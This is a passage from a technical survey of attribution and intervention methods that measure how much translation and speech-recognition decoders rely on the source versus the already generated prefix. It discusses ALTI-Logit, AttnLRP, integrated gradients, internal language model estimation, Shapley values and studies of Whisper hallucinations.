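ALTI-Logit (Ferrando et al., 2023) also explains one chosen token, but it splits the token's logit into contributions instead of propagating relevance back through every unit. The last state of a pre-norm decoder is a sum of vectors. The dot product of each vector with $U_w$, the column of the output matrix for token $w$, is that vector's positive or negative contribution to the logit of $w$. The final normalisation can be included by treating its standard deviation as fixed.

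Each attention output splits further into one vector $T_{t,j}^{\ell}$ per attended position. To assign these vectors to input tokens, the method uses ALTI's layer-by-layer shares. If $m_{j,s}^{\ell-1}$ is the share of token $s$ in the state at position $j$ before layer $\ell$, the token's score is

$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{j} m_{j,s}^{\ell-1} \left( T_{t,j}^{\ell} \cdot U_w \right) .$$

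In an example from the 2023 paper, a language model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". One state adds 10 to the logit for "time" and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so the score for "upon" is $10 \times \frac12 + 4 \times \frac14 = 6$.

The method can also explain why the model ranked one token above another, by subtracting the scores for the two tokens. This matters in the toy case from the beginning, where the prefix added $(4, 0)$ and the source added $(0, 1)$.

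| Explained quantity | From the prefix | From the source |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "dogs" | 4 | 1 |
| Logit of "cats" | 4 | −1 |
| "Dogs" minus "cats" | 0 | 2 |

The source supplies 20% of the logit of "dogs" but all of the difference between the logits of "dogs" and "cats". The same problem affects LRP when it starts from a single logit, because adding the same amount to all logits changes the total that LRP divides between source and prefix but leaves every probability the same.

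To test ALTI-Logit, Ferrando and colleagues used sentences in which a grammar rule determines the next word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for example, "report" requires "has" instead of "have". They scored each method by how highly it ranked the word that determines the next one, giving 1 if that word came first, one half if it came second, and so on. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

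| Method | Verb agreement, deciding word about 16 tokens back | Negative polarity words ("even" or "ever") |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.625 | 0.711 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.489 | 0.820 |
| Removing the word | 0.411 | 0.735 |
| Gradient times input | 0.256 | 0.586 |
| Random order | 0.226 | 0.594 |

ALTI-Logit was clearly best when the deciding word was far away, though not on every kind of sentence. The test assumes that the model uses the word the grammar rule points to. The model may get the answer right in some other way, in which case a faithful explanation would score badly.

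For translation, Ferrando and colleagues used only the logit changes from the cross-attention vectors, without tracing them to the input tokens. In the best layer of their German-English models, word alignments based on these changes had an average error rate of 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for alignments based on attention weights. This shows that the decoder uses sensible source words, but it doesn't measure how much the decoder relies on them compared with the prefix.

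A source share would be hard to calculate from ALTI-Logit even with both sets of scores, because the scores can be negative. The method also keeps the contribution of the feed-forward blocks separate instead of dividing it among the input tokens, so a large part of the logit may be assigned to neither the source nor the prefix.

### Gradients

The gradient of a logit measures how fast the logit changes when an input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the input itself gives a score for each token:

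$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i .$$

This takes one backward pass, the same operation that computes the updates during training. In a linear model, the scores would add up to the logit, apart from any constant. But attention isn't linear, because it multiplies weights by values. Suppose the prefix sets a weight of 0.5 and the source supplies a value of 4, so the output is 2. The source and the prefix each get a score of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, so the scores add up to 4, twice the actual output.

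Integrated gradients, the method that Železný and colleagues used for sign language, avoids the double counting. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, often zero, and averages the gradient along the straight path to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da .$$

The scores always add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output. In the example, a zero baseline gives the source and the prefix 1 each, so the source share is 50%. If the baseline instead removes only the source and keeps the weight at 0.5, the source gets 2 and the prefix gets 0, so the source share is 100%. Both shares are correct for their baselines, so the result depends on how the experimenter chooses to represent a missing source and a missing prefix.

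Gradient methods and LRP are closely related. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which studies forecasting models, computes LRP as the input times a gradient modified at the nonlinear steps, then averages the absolute values. Averaging absolute values is fine for ranking inputs, but it removes the signs, so the scores no longer add up to a fixed total.

The following table compares what the methods provide.

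| Method | Negative scores | What the scores add up to | Does it give a source share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive only | No | The logit, if every rule conserves relevance | Yes |
| LRP, signed | Yes | The logit, minus what biases and similar terms absorb | Only when neither side's total is negative |
| ALTI-Logit | Yes | Part of the logit, without the feed-forward blocks | No, only scores |
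| Gradient times input | Yes | No fixed total | No, only scores |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | The change in the logit from the baseline | Only for a stated baseline, and when neither total is negative |

### Newer rules for attention

The double counting in the gradient example also affects LRP. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rules Voita and colleagues used do not conserve relevance when attention multiplies weights by values. A rule made for linear layers gives the full relevance to the weights and again to the values. Dividing by the final total would still make the shares add up to 1, but tokens that the relevance reaches through more attention modules could get too much. The 2021 comparisons may still hold because all the models had the same architecture, but the double counting is a good reason not to treat the shares as exact proportions.

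Achtibat and colleagues also object to dividing the softmax's constant term equally among its inputs. An input of zero can then receive relevance, and the next step may have to divide by that zero. For one question about Mount Everest, relevance values reached about $10^{15}$, whereas AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. They therefore left the 2021 version out of their comparisons. However, in explaining the problem, they assume that a signed rule comes next. The positive-only rule divides by the sum of the positive parts, which is less likely to be near zero, so these extreme values may not have affected the 2021 results.

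AttnLRP changes both steps. It gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values, and it lets the softmax's constant term absorb relevance. If $s_i$ is the weight that the softmax gives to score $x_i$, and $R_i$ is the relevance of that weight, the score receives

$$x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big) .$$

The rules affect how much credit the prefix gets for directing attention. Suppose a cross-attention head reads two source positions with scores of 2 and 0, only the first position's value vector contributes to the output, and the output has a relevance of 1. AttnLRP passes 0.5 to the source through the value vector and 0.5 to the first attention weight, 0.88. From the weight's share, the formula passes only $2 \times (0.5 - 0.88 \times 0.5) = 0.12$ back to the score, and this is split equally between the decoder's query and the source's key. In total, the source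 receives 0.56, the decoder state receives 0.06, and the remaining 0.38 goes to the constant.

A simpler alternative treats the weights as fixed, which assigns the whole 1 to the source. Achtibat and colleagues compared it with AttnLRP on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They removed tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, fixed weights 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18.

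Another test used Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, to answer questions about a passage. The top-ranked token was part of the correct answer 94% of the time for AttnLRP, 91% for fixed weights, 60% for gradient times input and 10% for integrated gradients, so a fixed total doesn't guarantee a good ranking. This test measures how well a method finds the right place in the source, not the balance between source and prefix.

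Researchers have not settled on one rule since then. *RelP* (2025), which uses relevance to find the parts of a language model that perform a task, treats attention weights as fixed. *HiLRP* (2026) builds on AttnLRP for image models but also adopts the fixed-weight rule, because that rule conserves relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of LRP for Transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks. Two source shares labelled "LRP" may therefore come from quite different calculations.

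*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new architectures by defining a rule for each basic operation instead of each type of layer. Its algorithm normally waits until an operation has received relevance from everything that used its output. An encoder-decoder model needs this because every decoder layer passes relevance back to the encoder output.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) is the closest later work to the source-prefix analysis. It used AttnLRP to compare the total relevance of image or audio tokens with that of text tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, the image tokens received 10% of the relevance on 100 questions about whether an object was in a picture. In Qwen2-Audio, the audio tokens received 34% on 100 similar questions about sounds.

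They then adjusted the models' keys and values at each step to increase the image's or audio's share. LLaVA's image share rose to 17%, as intended, and the proportion of its picture descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%. The descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the objects that were there, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution.

This differs from the 2021 analysis because the text total covers only the input tokens, such as the question, and excludes the words the model has already written. Allouche and Keshet also rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 before comparing them, so the 10% may not be a proportion of the logit. A direct repeat would run AttnLRP on a translation model with its own prefixes and with random ones. If the source share still fell with random prefixes, the positive-only rule could not be the cause of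 the drop.

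## Disturbing or removing one of the two inputs

Unlike the tracing methods, an intervention changes something and runs the model again. The change may be adding a little noise, removing the source or removing a module. Larger changes show more closely what the decoder would do without an input, but they also take the model further from the conditions it was trained under.

### A little noise

The gentlest version is the noise test that Ferrando and Costa-jussà used alongside their attention analysis. For the source contribution, they ran the model $N$ times with noisy source embeddings and took the variance of the reference word's probability:

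$$C_{\text{source}}(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat x^{(n)}) - \bar P\right)^2 .$$

Here $\hat x^{(n)}$ is the source with the $n$-th sample of noise, and $\bar P$ is the average probability over the $N$ runs. To measure the prefix contribution, they added noise to the prefix embeddings instead. Embeddings differ in norm, so they set the standard deviation of the noise to 1% of each embedding's norm. If each entry gets its own noise, an embedding with 512 entries moves by about $0.01\sqrt{512}$, or 23%, of its norm.

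Suppose the decoder gives "dogs" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 in four runs with a noisy source, and 0.78, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.74 in four runs with a noisy prefix. The variances are 0.0125 and 0.0005. Dividing the source variance by the sum of the two gives a source share of 96%. Because the two variances have no fixed total, this share only compares how sensitive the probability is to each input.

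The comparison is also local. For small noise, the variance is roughly the squared gradient of the probability times the variance of the noise, so it measures the slope around the actual input. This slope is close to zero when the model is confident. With two candidate words, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the probability by $P(1-P)$ times as much. This factor falls from 0.25 at a probability of 50% to 0.0099 at 99%, and squaring it makes the variance more than 600 times smaller. Both contributions can therefore be close to zero at a step where the decoder needs the source. The ratio of the two is safer to compare across steps, although a longer prefix also has more embeddings to disturb.

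To see which prefix words mattered, Ferrando and Costa-jussà averaged the size of the gradient at each prefix embedding over the noisy runs. "Begin" mattered most for predicting "by", and "thanking" strongly influenced the prediction of "for".

### Running the decoder without its source

A bolder experiment replaces the source $x$ with a substitute $x'$ that says nothing about the sentence. One can then compare either the log-probability of the chosen word or the whole distribution over the vocabulary:

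$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x')}, \qquad D_t = \sum_{w} P(w \mid y_{<t}, x)\, \log \frac{P(w \mid y_{<t}, x)}{P(w \mid y_{<t}, x')} .$$

If removing the source reduces the probability of "dogs" from 0.9 to 0.02, $\Delta_t$ is 3.8 (with natural logarithms). If it reduces the probability of "of" from 0.95 to 0.8, $\Delta_t$ is 0.17. $\Delta_t$ misses changes in the probabilities of other words, which the second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, includes. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with the source, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 without it. For the first candidate $\Delta_t$ is 0, while the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42.

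Ma, Li and Koehn (2018), in *An Analysis of Source Context Dependency in Neural Machine Translation*, used the KL divergence to measure how much German-English models depend on the source. Their recurrent decoders carried a hidden state from one step to the next and received the source as a "context vector", a weighted sum of the encoder's states. They ran an auxiliary decoder alongside the main one. It had the same parameters and received the words the main decoder wrote, but its context vector was zero at every step. This method requires no extra training.

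The auxiliary decoder also kept its own hidden states. If the researchers had zeroed the context vector only at the current step, the hidden state would still have contained source information from earlier steps. A Transformer has the same problem because self-attention reads earlier states, so removing the source completely means switching off cross-attention at every position in every layer.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the auxiliary decoder still worked as a language model by measuring its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words in the model's prediction. On legal texts its perplexity was 44.0, compared with 38.1 for a model that uses the last two words and 19.8 for a recurrent language model. On a translation of the Koran it was 103.7, worse than the 86.3 of a model that uses only one word. The auxiliary decoder had therefore learned something about English,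 but it was a weak language model.

As one would expect, adpositions and particles depended least on the source, and numbers had high scores. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's attention counts showed a similar pattern, with a different architecture and a very different measure. In one sentence, "electr" depended heavily on the source, but the next piece, "onics", hardly depended on it. The first word, "after", had a very high score despite being a function word, because there was no earlier text to predict it from. In medical documents, determiners even scored higher than nouns. Ma and colleagues suggest that the nouns in these repetitive texts are easy to guess, and that the decoder may need the source to choose "an" before "apple". Scores fell as sentences got longer.

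They then trained five models, each on a different subject, and tested each model on all five subjects. Every model depended most on the source when translating its own subject. The Koran model's average, for instance, was 3.14 on Koran text and about 1.8 to 2.0 on the other subjects. They suggest that this weaker dependence on the source outside a model's own subject may explain why models often write fluent but wrong translations of unfamiliar texts.

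The divergence is harder to interpret when comparing different models, because a high value doesn't mean that the decoder is using the source well. The legal model had an average divergence of 3.38 on the Koran, where models from an earlier study of the same task had a BLEU score of only 1.3. The film-subtitle model averaged 1.49 on subtitles, with a BLEU score of 25.9. The divergence also depends on how confident the main decoder is and how badly the auxiliary decoder performs.

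Voita and colleagues object that the main model may be using the source even if an auxiliary decoder can produce a similar distribution. They are right, since the main decoder may use "vor" to write "of" even where "afraid" would have been enough. A small divergence therefore shows only that the decoder could have done without the source at that step. Voita and colleagues describe the second decoder as trained, whereas Ma and colleagues say it needs no training, but the objection holds either way.

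### The language model inside a speech recogniser

Speech researchers run decoders without a source for a practical reason. They have far more text than transcribed speech, so they often add the score of a separate language model to the recogniser's own. But the recogniser has already learned from its transcripts which word sequences are common. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, therefore subtract an estimate of this internal language model:

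$$\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda_1 \log P_{\text{ext}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda_2 \log P_{\text{int}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) .$$

The exact internal language model averages the recogniser's predictions over all possible recordings, weighted by how likely each recording is given the prefix:

$$P_{\text{int}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_{x} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\, P(x \mid y_{<t}) .$$

Nobody can compute this sum, so Meng and colleagues set the context vector to zero instead. This approximation works only if the logits are roughly the sum of a source part and a prefix part, so that a given source raises the logit of "dogs" by the same amount whatever the prefix. That is a strong assumption for a decoder that uses the prefix to locate the next part of the recording.

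An attention-based recogniser trained on 30,000 hours of Microsoft recordings had a word error rate of 8.61% on audiobooks. Adding an external language model's score reduced this to 5.33%, and also subtracting the internal language model's score reduced it to 4.87%. However, the best weight for the internal score was only 0.10, while the derivation from probability theory gives it a weight of 1. The gain therefore shows that the internal estimate is useful, but it is weak evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

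The internal language model had a perplexity of 796.7, compared with 30.1 for a separate language model trained on the same transcripts. Random guessing would give about 4,000. An RNN-T, a different type of recogniser with a separate network for the prefix, had an internal perplexity of 99.4. Meng and colleagues conclude that an attention decoder needs the encoder's help to model language. But the decoder may also do badly just because it has never received a zero context vector before. The attention decoder's internal perplexity fell early in training and then rose, which fits both explanations.

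### What to put in place of the source

Later work on speech recognition shows how much the result depends on the choice of substitute. *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (2022) compared the zero vector with Mini-LSTM, a small network trained to produce a better substitute. The table shows the perplexity of the internal language model for recognisers with three types of encoder.

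| Encoder | Zero vector | Trained replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (BLSTM) | 387 | 240 |
| Transformer | 6,247 | 460 |
| Conformer | 3,271 | 477 |

When a zero vector replaces the context vector, the language model inside the recogniser with a Transformer encoder appears 16 times worse than the one inside the recogniser with a recurrent encoder. With the trained replacement, the gap is less than twofold. The paper attributes this difference to the recurrent encoder's context vectors being spread symmetrically, so that zero can reasonably replace them, an assumption that doesn't suit the other encoders.

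In a standard post-norm Transformer, the encoder ends with a layer normalisation that keeps its output vectors far from zero length, so an encoder output of zero is unnatural. Setting the cross-attention output to zero is less extreme, because trained translation models already shrink it at some steps by attending to the end-of-sentence token. However, it is unusual for this output to be small at every step and in every layer.

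*Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models* (2021) replaced the source with the average encoder state or the average context vector over all the training data. For speech recognition, both worked better than replacing it with zero, and Mini-LSTM, which the same paper introduced, worked best. Like zero, an average isn't a typical vector, since averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter one.

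Researchers train Mini-LSTM to minimize perplexity, so some of the measured skill may come from Mini-LSTM rather than the decoder. A low perplexity also doesn't prove that the estimate is close to the true average over recordings. Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues warn in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) that internal estimates may not always be accurate, and they train a model to represent the difference between the external and internal scores directly. Mini-LSTM is still in use, for example in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026).

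An experimenter can also substitute another real source, which keeps the encoder output realistic but adds misleading information. Suppose that 30% of sources mention dogs when the translation begins "She is afraid of", and that the model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.9 if the source mentions dogs and 0.01 if it doesn't. The weighted average in the definition above is then $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.277$, so the real source increases the log-probability by 1.2. If the experimenter replaces "Hunden" with "Spinnen" (spiders), the probability falls to 0.01 and the log-probability falls by 4.5, most of which is due to the wrong information.

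| Replacement for the source | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | Needs no data or training | The encoder may never produce them |
| Average vectors | Keeps what all sources have in common | Shorter than real vectors and the same at every position |
| Silence or an empty sentence | Passes through the real encoder | The model may have learned a special response to it |
| Another source | Realistic encoder output | Favours other words and may contradict the prefix |
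| Trained replacement | Gives the best language model | May add knowledge of its own |

The prefix is harder to replace because it also shows how far the translation has progressed. If the experimenter deletes "She is afraid of", the decoder will probably start the sentence again with "She". The probability of "dogs" falls, but mainly because it is the wrong first word. Random prefixes of the same length, like the ones Voita and colleagues used, keep the position but add misleading words.

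### Taking out a module

Yang and colleagues removed whole modules from the decoder, training a new model each time. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English.

| Decoder | German | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.45 | 32.24 | 40.39 |
| Cross-attention before self-attention | 27.61 | 33.62 | 40.89 |
| No self-attention | 22.76 | 30.06 | 37.56 |
| No feed-forward blocks | 27.29 | 33.15 | 40.07 |

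Self-attention is the only module that moves information between output positions. Without it, the decoder receives the latest word and its position but no earlier words, yet it keeps 83% of the BLEU score for German and 93% for the other two languages. This suggests that much of translation needs only a short prefix, though BLEU is not very good at detecting problems that span a whole sentence.

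Without self-attention, the German model's error rate for matching words also rose from 0.37 to 0.54, so the fall in BLEU reflects more than the loss of prefix information.

These experiments show how well a decoder can learn to work without a module, not how much a trained decoder uses it. A model trained without the module can learn to compensate for its absence. Removing self-attention from a trained model would probably do far more damage, but some of that damage would occur because the model was never trained to work without it. The feed-forward result has the same limit, so it doesn't justify ALTI+'s choice to skip feed-forward blocks in a decoder that has them.

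Yang and colleagues also trained a small decoder to reconstruct the source sentence from the states in each layer. The reconstruction improved through the lower layers but got worse in the highest one. The translation decoder therefore seems to discard some source information near its last layer, a loss that ALTI+ can't represent. When the source was reconstructed from the cross-attention outputs instead, the change from improving to worsening came at the third or fourth layer. Lower layers gathered information from many source words, and higher layers concentrated on the ones to translate next.

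### When the effects don't add up

Even a perfect replacement wouldn't produce a unique source share, because the source and the prefix interact. Let $v$ be the score of the correct word, for example its log-probability minus the log-probability when both inputs are missing. $v$ might be 0 with neither input, 1 with either input alone and 4 with both. Removing either input when both are present then lowers $v$ by 3, so the two drops add up to 6, although the total is only 4. Adding either input when both are missing raises $v$ by only 1.

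The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages these two ways of counting. For the source it is

$$\phi_{\text{source}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{source}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{prefix})\big].$$

In the example this gives $\frac12(1) + \frac12(3) = 2$ for each input. The values always add up to the total, here 4.

In a second case, the score is 3 with either input alone and 3 with both. Removing one doesn't change the score, so an experimenter who tests only by removing one input would conclude that neither matters, even though each contains the answer.

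| Measure, for the source or the prefix | Inputs that work together | Inputs that duplicate each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing it | 3 | 0 |
| Gain from adding it to nothing | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each input. This rule is fair, but nothing in the model requires it. One could instead count the prefix first, as in a language model, and credit the source with whatever it then adds. In the first case, this gives 1 to the prefix and 3 to the source. The Shapley value also requires scores with the source replaced, with the prefix replaced and with both replaced. Reporting these three scores alongside the score with both inputs intact is more informative than reporting any single split.

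### Effects that pass through the prefix

The experiments so far keep the prefix fixed when the source changes, so they measure the source's direct effect on one step. But the decoder generated the prefix from the source, so the total effect also includes any changes to the earlier words.

Suppose the experimenter changes the source sentence from "Sie hat Angst vor Hunden" to "Sie hat Interesse an Hunden". If the prefix is fixed as "She is afraid", the model probably still writes "of" at step 4, so the direct effect is small. If the model writes its own prefix, it produces "She is interested" and continues with "in", so the total effect is large, and most of it passes through the prefix.

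The direct effect is the better measure of the balance between the two inputs at a single decoding step. Ma and colleagues' auxiliary decoder measures this effect, since it receives the main decoder's words. The total effect better shows whether the finished translation follows the source. Even if the source has a small direct effect at nearly every step, the decoder may still translate well if its first few words come from the source and the rest follow from them. Keeping the original source but using the prefix that the model wrote from the changed source measures the indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects measured this way need not add up to the total, for the same reason that the effects of two removals don't.

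Total effects are hard to measure step by step because the two outputs may no longer line up after the first changed word. Step 4, for example, can fall at different points in the two sentences. Researchers therefore often measure a property of the whole output, such as whether it repeats itself.

### Repetitions and invented text in Whisper

Two studies of Whisper's large-v3 version did this in 2025, and at first sight they disagree about which attention module causes its hallucinations.

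Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, studied repetition, where Whisper may write a phrase hundreds of times. They collected 102 recordings in English and Japanese that tend to trigger it. For each of the 32 decoder layers, they changed the output of cross-attention, self-attention or the feed-forward block. In one version they set the output to zero. In the other, called patching, they replaced it with the output from a clean recording that causes no repetition:

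$$\tilde a = (1 - \alpha)\, a_{\text{original}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{reference}} .$$

Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. One cross-attention head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1% on its own. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect.

The percentages for layer 23 and for the single head add up to far more than 100%, so if both refer to the same recordings, either of two changes must stop the repetition in many cases. A component that can stop a repetition is not necessarily its only cause, and because of the interaction problem, adding up success rates doesn't show how much each component contributes. A single changed word may also be enough to break the loop, because new words become part of the prefix. A transcript that no longer repeats may still be wrong.

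In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 8,732 clips of city noise without speech and counted any text as a hallucination. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips, although for 55.2% it was just the word "so". The researchers then masked decoder self-attention heads by number, from 0 to 19.

| Masked self-attention heads | Clips with invented text | Word error rate on clean speech | Word error rate on harder speech |
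|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

The effects of masking different heads are far from additive. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than masking head 1 alone, and adding head 0 to the best combination made everything worse. Wang and colleagues also report that masking any of 12 other heads increased hallucination. But the rate was already 99.97% before masking, so the increase can't have involved more than about three clips and means very little.

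The phrase "three heads" is also a little misleading. The researchers later fine-tuned heads 1, 6 and 11 in every decoder layer, which is 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads. If the masks covered the same heads, each number refers to 32 different heads, one per layer. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect head 1 in one layer to do the same thing as head 1 in the next.

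The three heads were fine-tuned on 105 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, Whisper wrote text for only 15.51% of the clips, and its error rates on speech rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole decoder reduced invented text to 0.01%, but the error rate on speech reached 100%, so a model that has stopped transcribing speech can look perfect in a hallucination test. The result with three heads shows that training them is a good way to reduce invented text. It is weaker evidence that these heads caused the problem, because there was no comparison in which three other heads got the same training.

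The two studies need not conflict, since Glazer and colleagues tested recordings that make Whisper repeat itself, while Wang and colleagues tested noise that should produce no text. A repetition plausibly starts when cross-attention keeps returning to the same part of the recording, in which case patching cross-attention would let the decoder move on. Noise contains no words, so the decoder may write a common word such as "so" based on patterns it learned in training, and self-attention could matter more. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

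Glazer and colleagues changed self-attention in one layer at a time, so other layers may have compensated. Wang and colleagues apparently masked heads in all layers at once, but they did not mask cross-attention. A natural next experiment is to apply both interventions to both sets of recordings.

In another experiment, Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings with an unexpected word in a familiar phrase, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Patching with activations from white noise recovered the spoken word in 136 of the 153, and changing the encoder alone was enough in 130. The researchers tried many components, so each recording had many chances to succeed. Still, the result suggests that the encoder output already contains guesses about which words are likely, so a decoder can rely heavily on that output and still write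 something the speaker never said.

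## Checking a measurement before relying on it

There is no reference value for a prediction's source share, because the number depends on the rule for dividing the total. But we can still check a method at decoding steps where we know in advance which input the decoder needs. If it gets those steps wrong, it isn't worth using on the others.

### Steps with a known answer

The table gives four such cases. "Removal" means replacing the source with something uninformative and measuring how far the probability of the word falls.

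| Case | Norm of the cross-attention output | Source share (LRP or ALTI+) | Effect of removal | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated source, same prefix, same word | No right answer | LRP: lower than with the real source. ALTI+: no right answer | None, or the word becomes more likely | LRP gives the same share for both sources |
| Later piece of a split word | Lower than at the first piece | Lower than at the first piece | Much smaller than at the first piece | The two pieces look alike |
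| End of a fixed phrase | Lower than at names and numbers | Lower than at names and numbers | Small | The word looks like a name |
| First token | No right answer | 100% if the start token doesn't count | Large | Without the source, predictions still differ between sentences |

For the unrelated source, the experimenter keeps the prefix "She is afraid of" and the word "dogs", but gives the encoder a German sentence about train times. Nothing in that sentence favours "dogs" over "cats". The method has to go on explaining "dogs", because the model's new favourite may be a word about trains, and a high source share would be correct for that word. ALTI+ gives every candidate word the same share, so it can't take this test properly. Swapping the prefix instead has no known answer, since the decoder may follow either input. (It relied less on the source when Voita and colleagues tried random prefixes.)

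The later pieces of a word make a better test for most methods. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) expect the source contribution to be lower at a token that completes a word. The best examples are words whose first pieces leave only one likely ending. "Electr" is less suitable because it could continue as "electric", "electricity" or "electronics", so the decoder may need the source to choose.

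When a decoder writes a fixed phrase such as "ladies and gentlemen", the source usually contains the phrase too, so a tracing method may correctly assign a good part of "gentlemen" to the source. Deleting "meine Damen und Herren" from the German sentence gives a clearer test, because if the decoder still writes "gentlemen" after "ladies and", the prefix must have supplied it. Attention rollout fails on both fixed phrases and split words, because its source share for a six-layer model is 98.4% at every step.

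The first token is mainly useful for checking the code. Without the source, the decoder has only the start token as input, so it must predict the same first word for every sentence. If the predictions differ, some source information is still reaching the decoder, perhaps because the code switched off cross-attention in only some layers. The source share is less useful at this step because it is always 100% by Voita and colleagues' convention.

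These tests check the order of the shares, not their size. Squaring every source share would turn 80% into 64% and 50% into 25% without changing the results in the table.

### A baseline for the falling source share

A common finding is that decoders rely less on the source as the output gets longer. Some of that fall may only reflect the growing number of prefix tokens. Suppose every token contributes the same amount, whether it is in the source or the prefix. With $S$ source tokens and $t-1$ prefix tokens (not counting the start token), the source share is

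$$\frac{S}{S + t - 1}.$$

Voita and colleagues averaged over sentences with, for example, 20 source tokens and 23 output tokens. For these lengths, the baseline is 95% at step 2, 67% at step 11 and 48% at step 23. The source share halves even for a decoder that has no preference for either input at any step, so a falling curve is evidence of a shift towards the prefix only if it falls faster than this baseline. If the start token is counted, the denominator is $S + t$, and the baseline is 91% at step 2 and 47% at step 23.

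The baseline falls by only about one percentage point between steps 22 and 23, so it can't explain the sharp drop at the end-of-sentence token.

Dividing each side by its number of tokens makes the comparison easier:

$$q_t = \frac{R_t(\text{source})/S}{R_t(\text{prefix})/(t-1)} .$$

When $q_t$ is 1, the average source token contributes as much as the average prefix token. Suppose there are 20 source tokens, and the source share is 70% at step 11 and 60% at step 21. $q_t$ rises from about 1.2 to 1.5, so the average source token contributes more relative to the average prefix token, even though the source share has fallen. Voita and colleagues used a similar correction when they compared source positions, scaling the results so that the average source token scored 1.

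Entropy also needs a baseline, because it can rise simply because the prefix gets longer. If a model spreads its attention evenly over the $t-1$ prefix tokens, the entropy is $\ln(t-1)$, which grows from 0 at step 2 to 3.1 at step 23. Voita and colleagues found that the entropy of the prefix contributions was higher for longer prefixes, and they conclude that the model uses longer contexts in a non-trivial way. A model that spread its attention evenly and learned nothing from the context would show the same rise.

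Averages over sentences of different lengths are harder to interpret, because only the longer sentences reach the late steps. At step 20, the baseline is 51% for a source of 20 tokens and 68% for a source of 40. As the short sentences drop out, an average curve can flatten or even rise without any change in the decoder. Voita and colleagues avoided this by fixing the source and target lengths.

Equal contribution is only a reference point. It is unlikely in a real decoder, because the latest prefix token has its own route through the residual connection. ALTI+ scores also don't automatically change with the number of tokens, because the prefix enters each cross-attention block as a single vector, however long it is. A fall measured with ALTI+ is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than a fall in a measure that sums a separate score for each token, such as gradient size. Running the same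 method on an untrained copy of the model would give a baseline that includes these architectural effects.

### Why norms need a different baseline

The formula suits measures that give each token a part of the total and then add up the parts. An attention output isn't such a total, because the attention weights add up to 1 and an extra prefix token only takes weight from the others. If all the value vectors were the same, the self-attention output would have the same length at step 2 and at step 23.

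In practice the value vectors point in different directions, so their average is shorter than the vectors themselves. For $n$ unrelated vectors of length 1 with equal weights, the average has a length of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Self-attention includes the start token, so it averages 2 vectors at step 2 and 23 vectors at step 23, and the length of its output falls from 0.71 to 0.21. Cross-attention averages 20 vectors at every step, so the length of its output stays at 0.22. The source share by norm rises from 24% to 52%, while the equal-contribution baseline falls from 95% to 48%.

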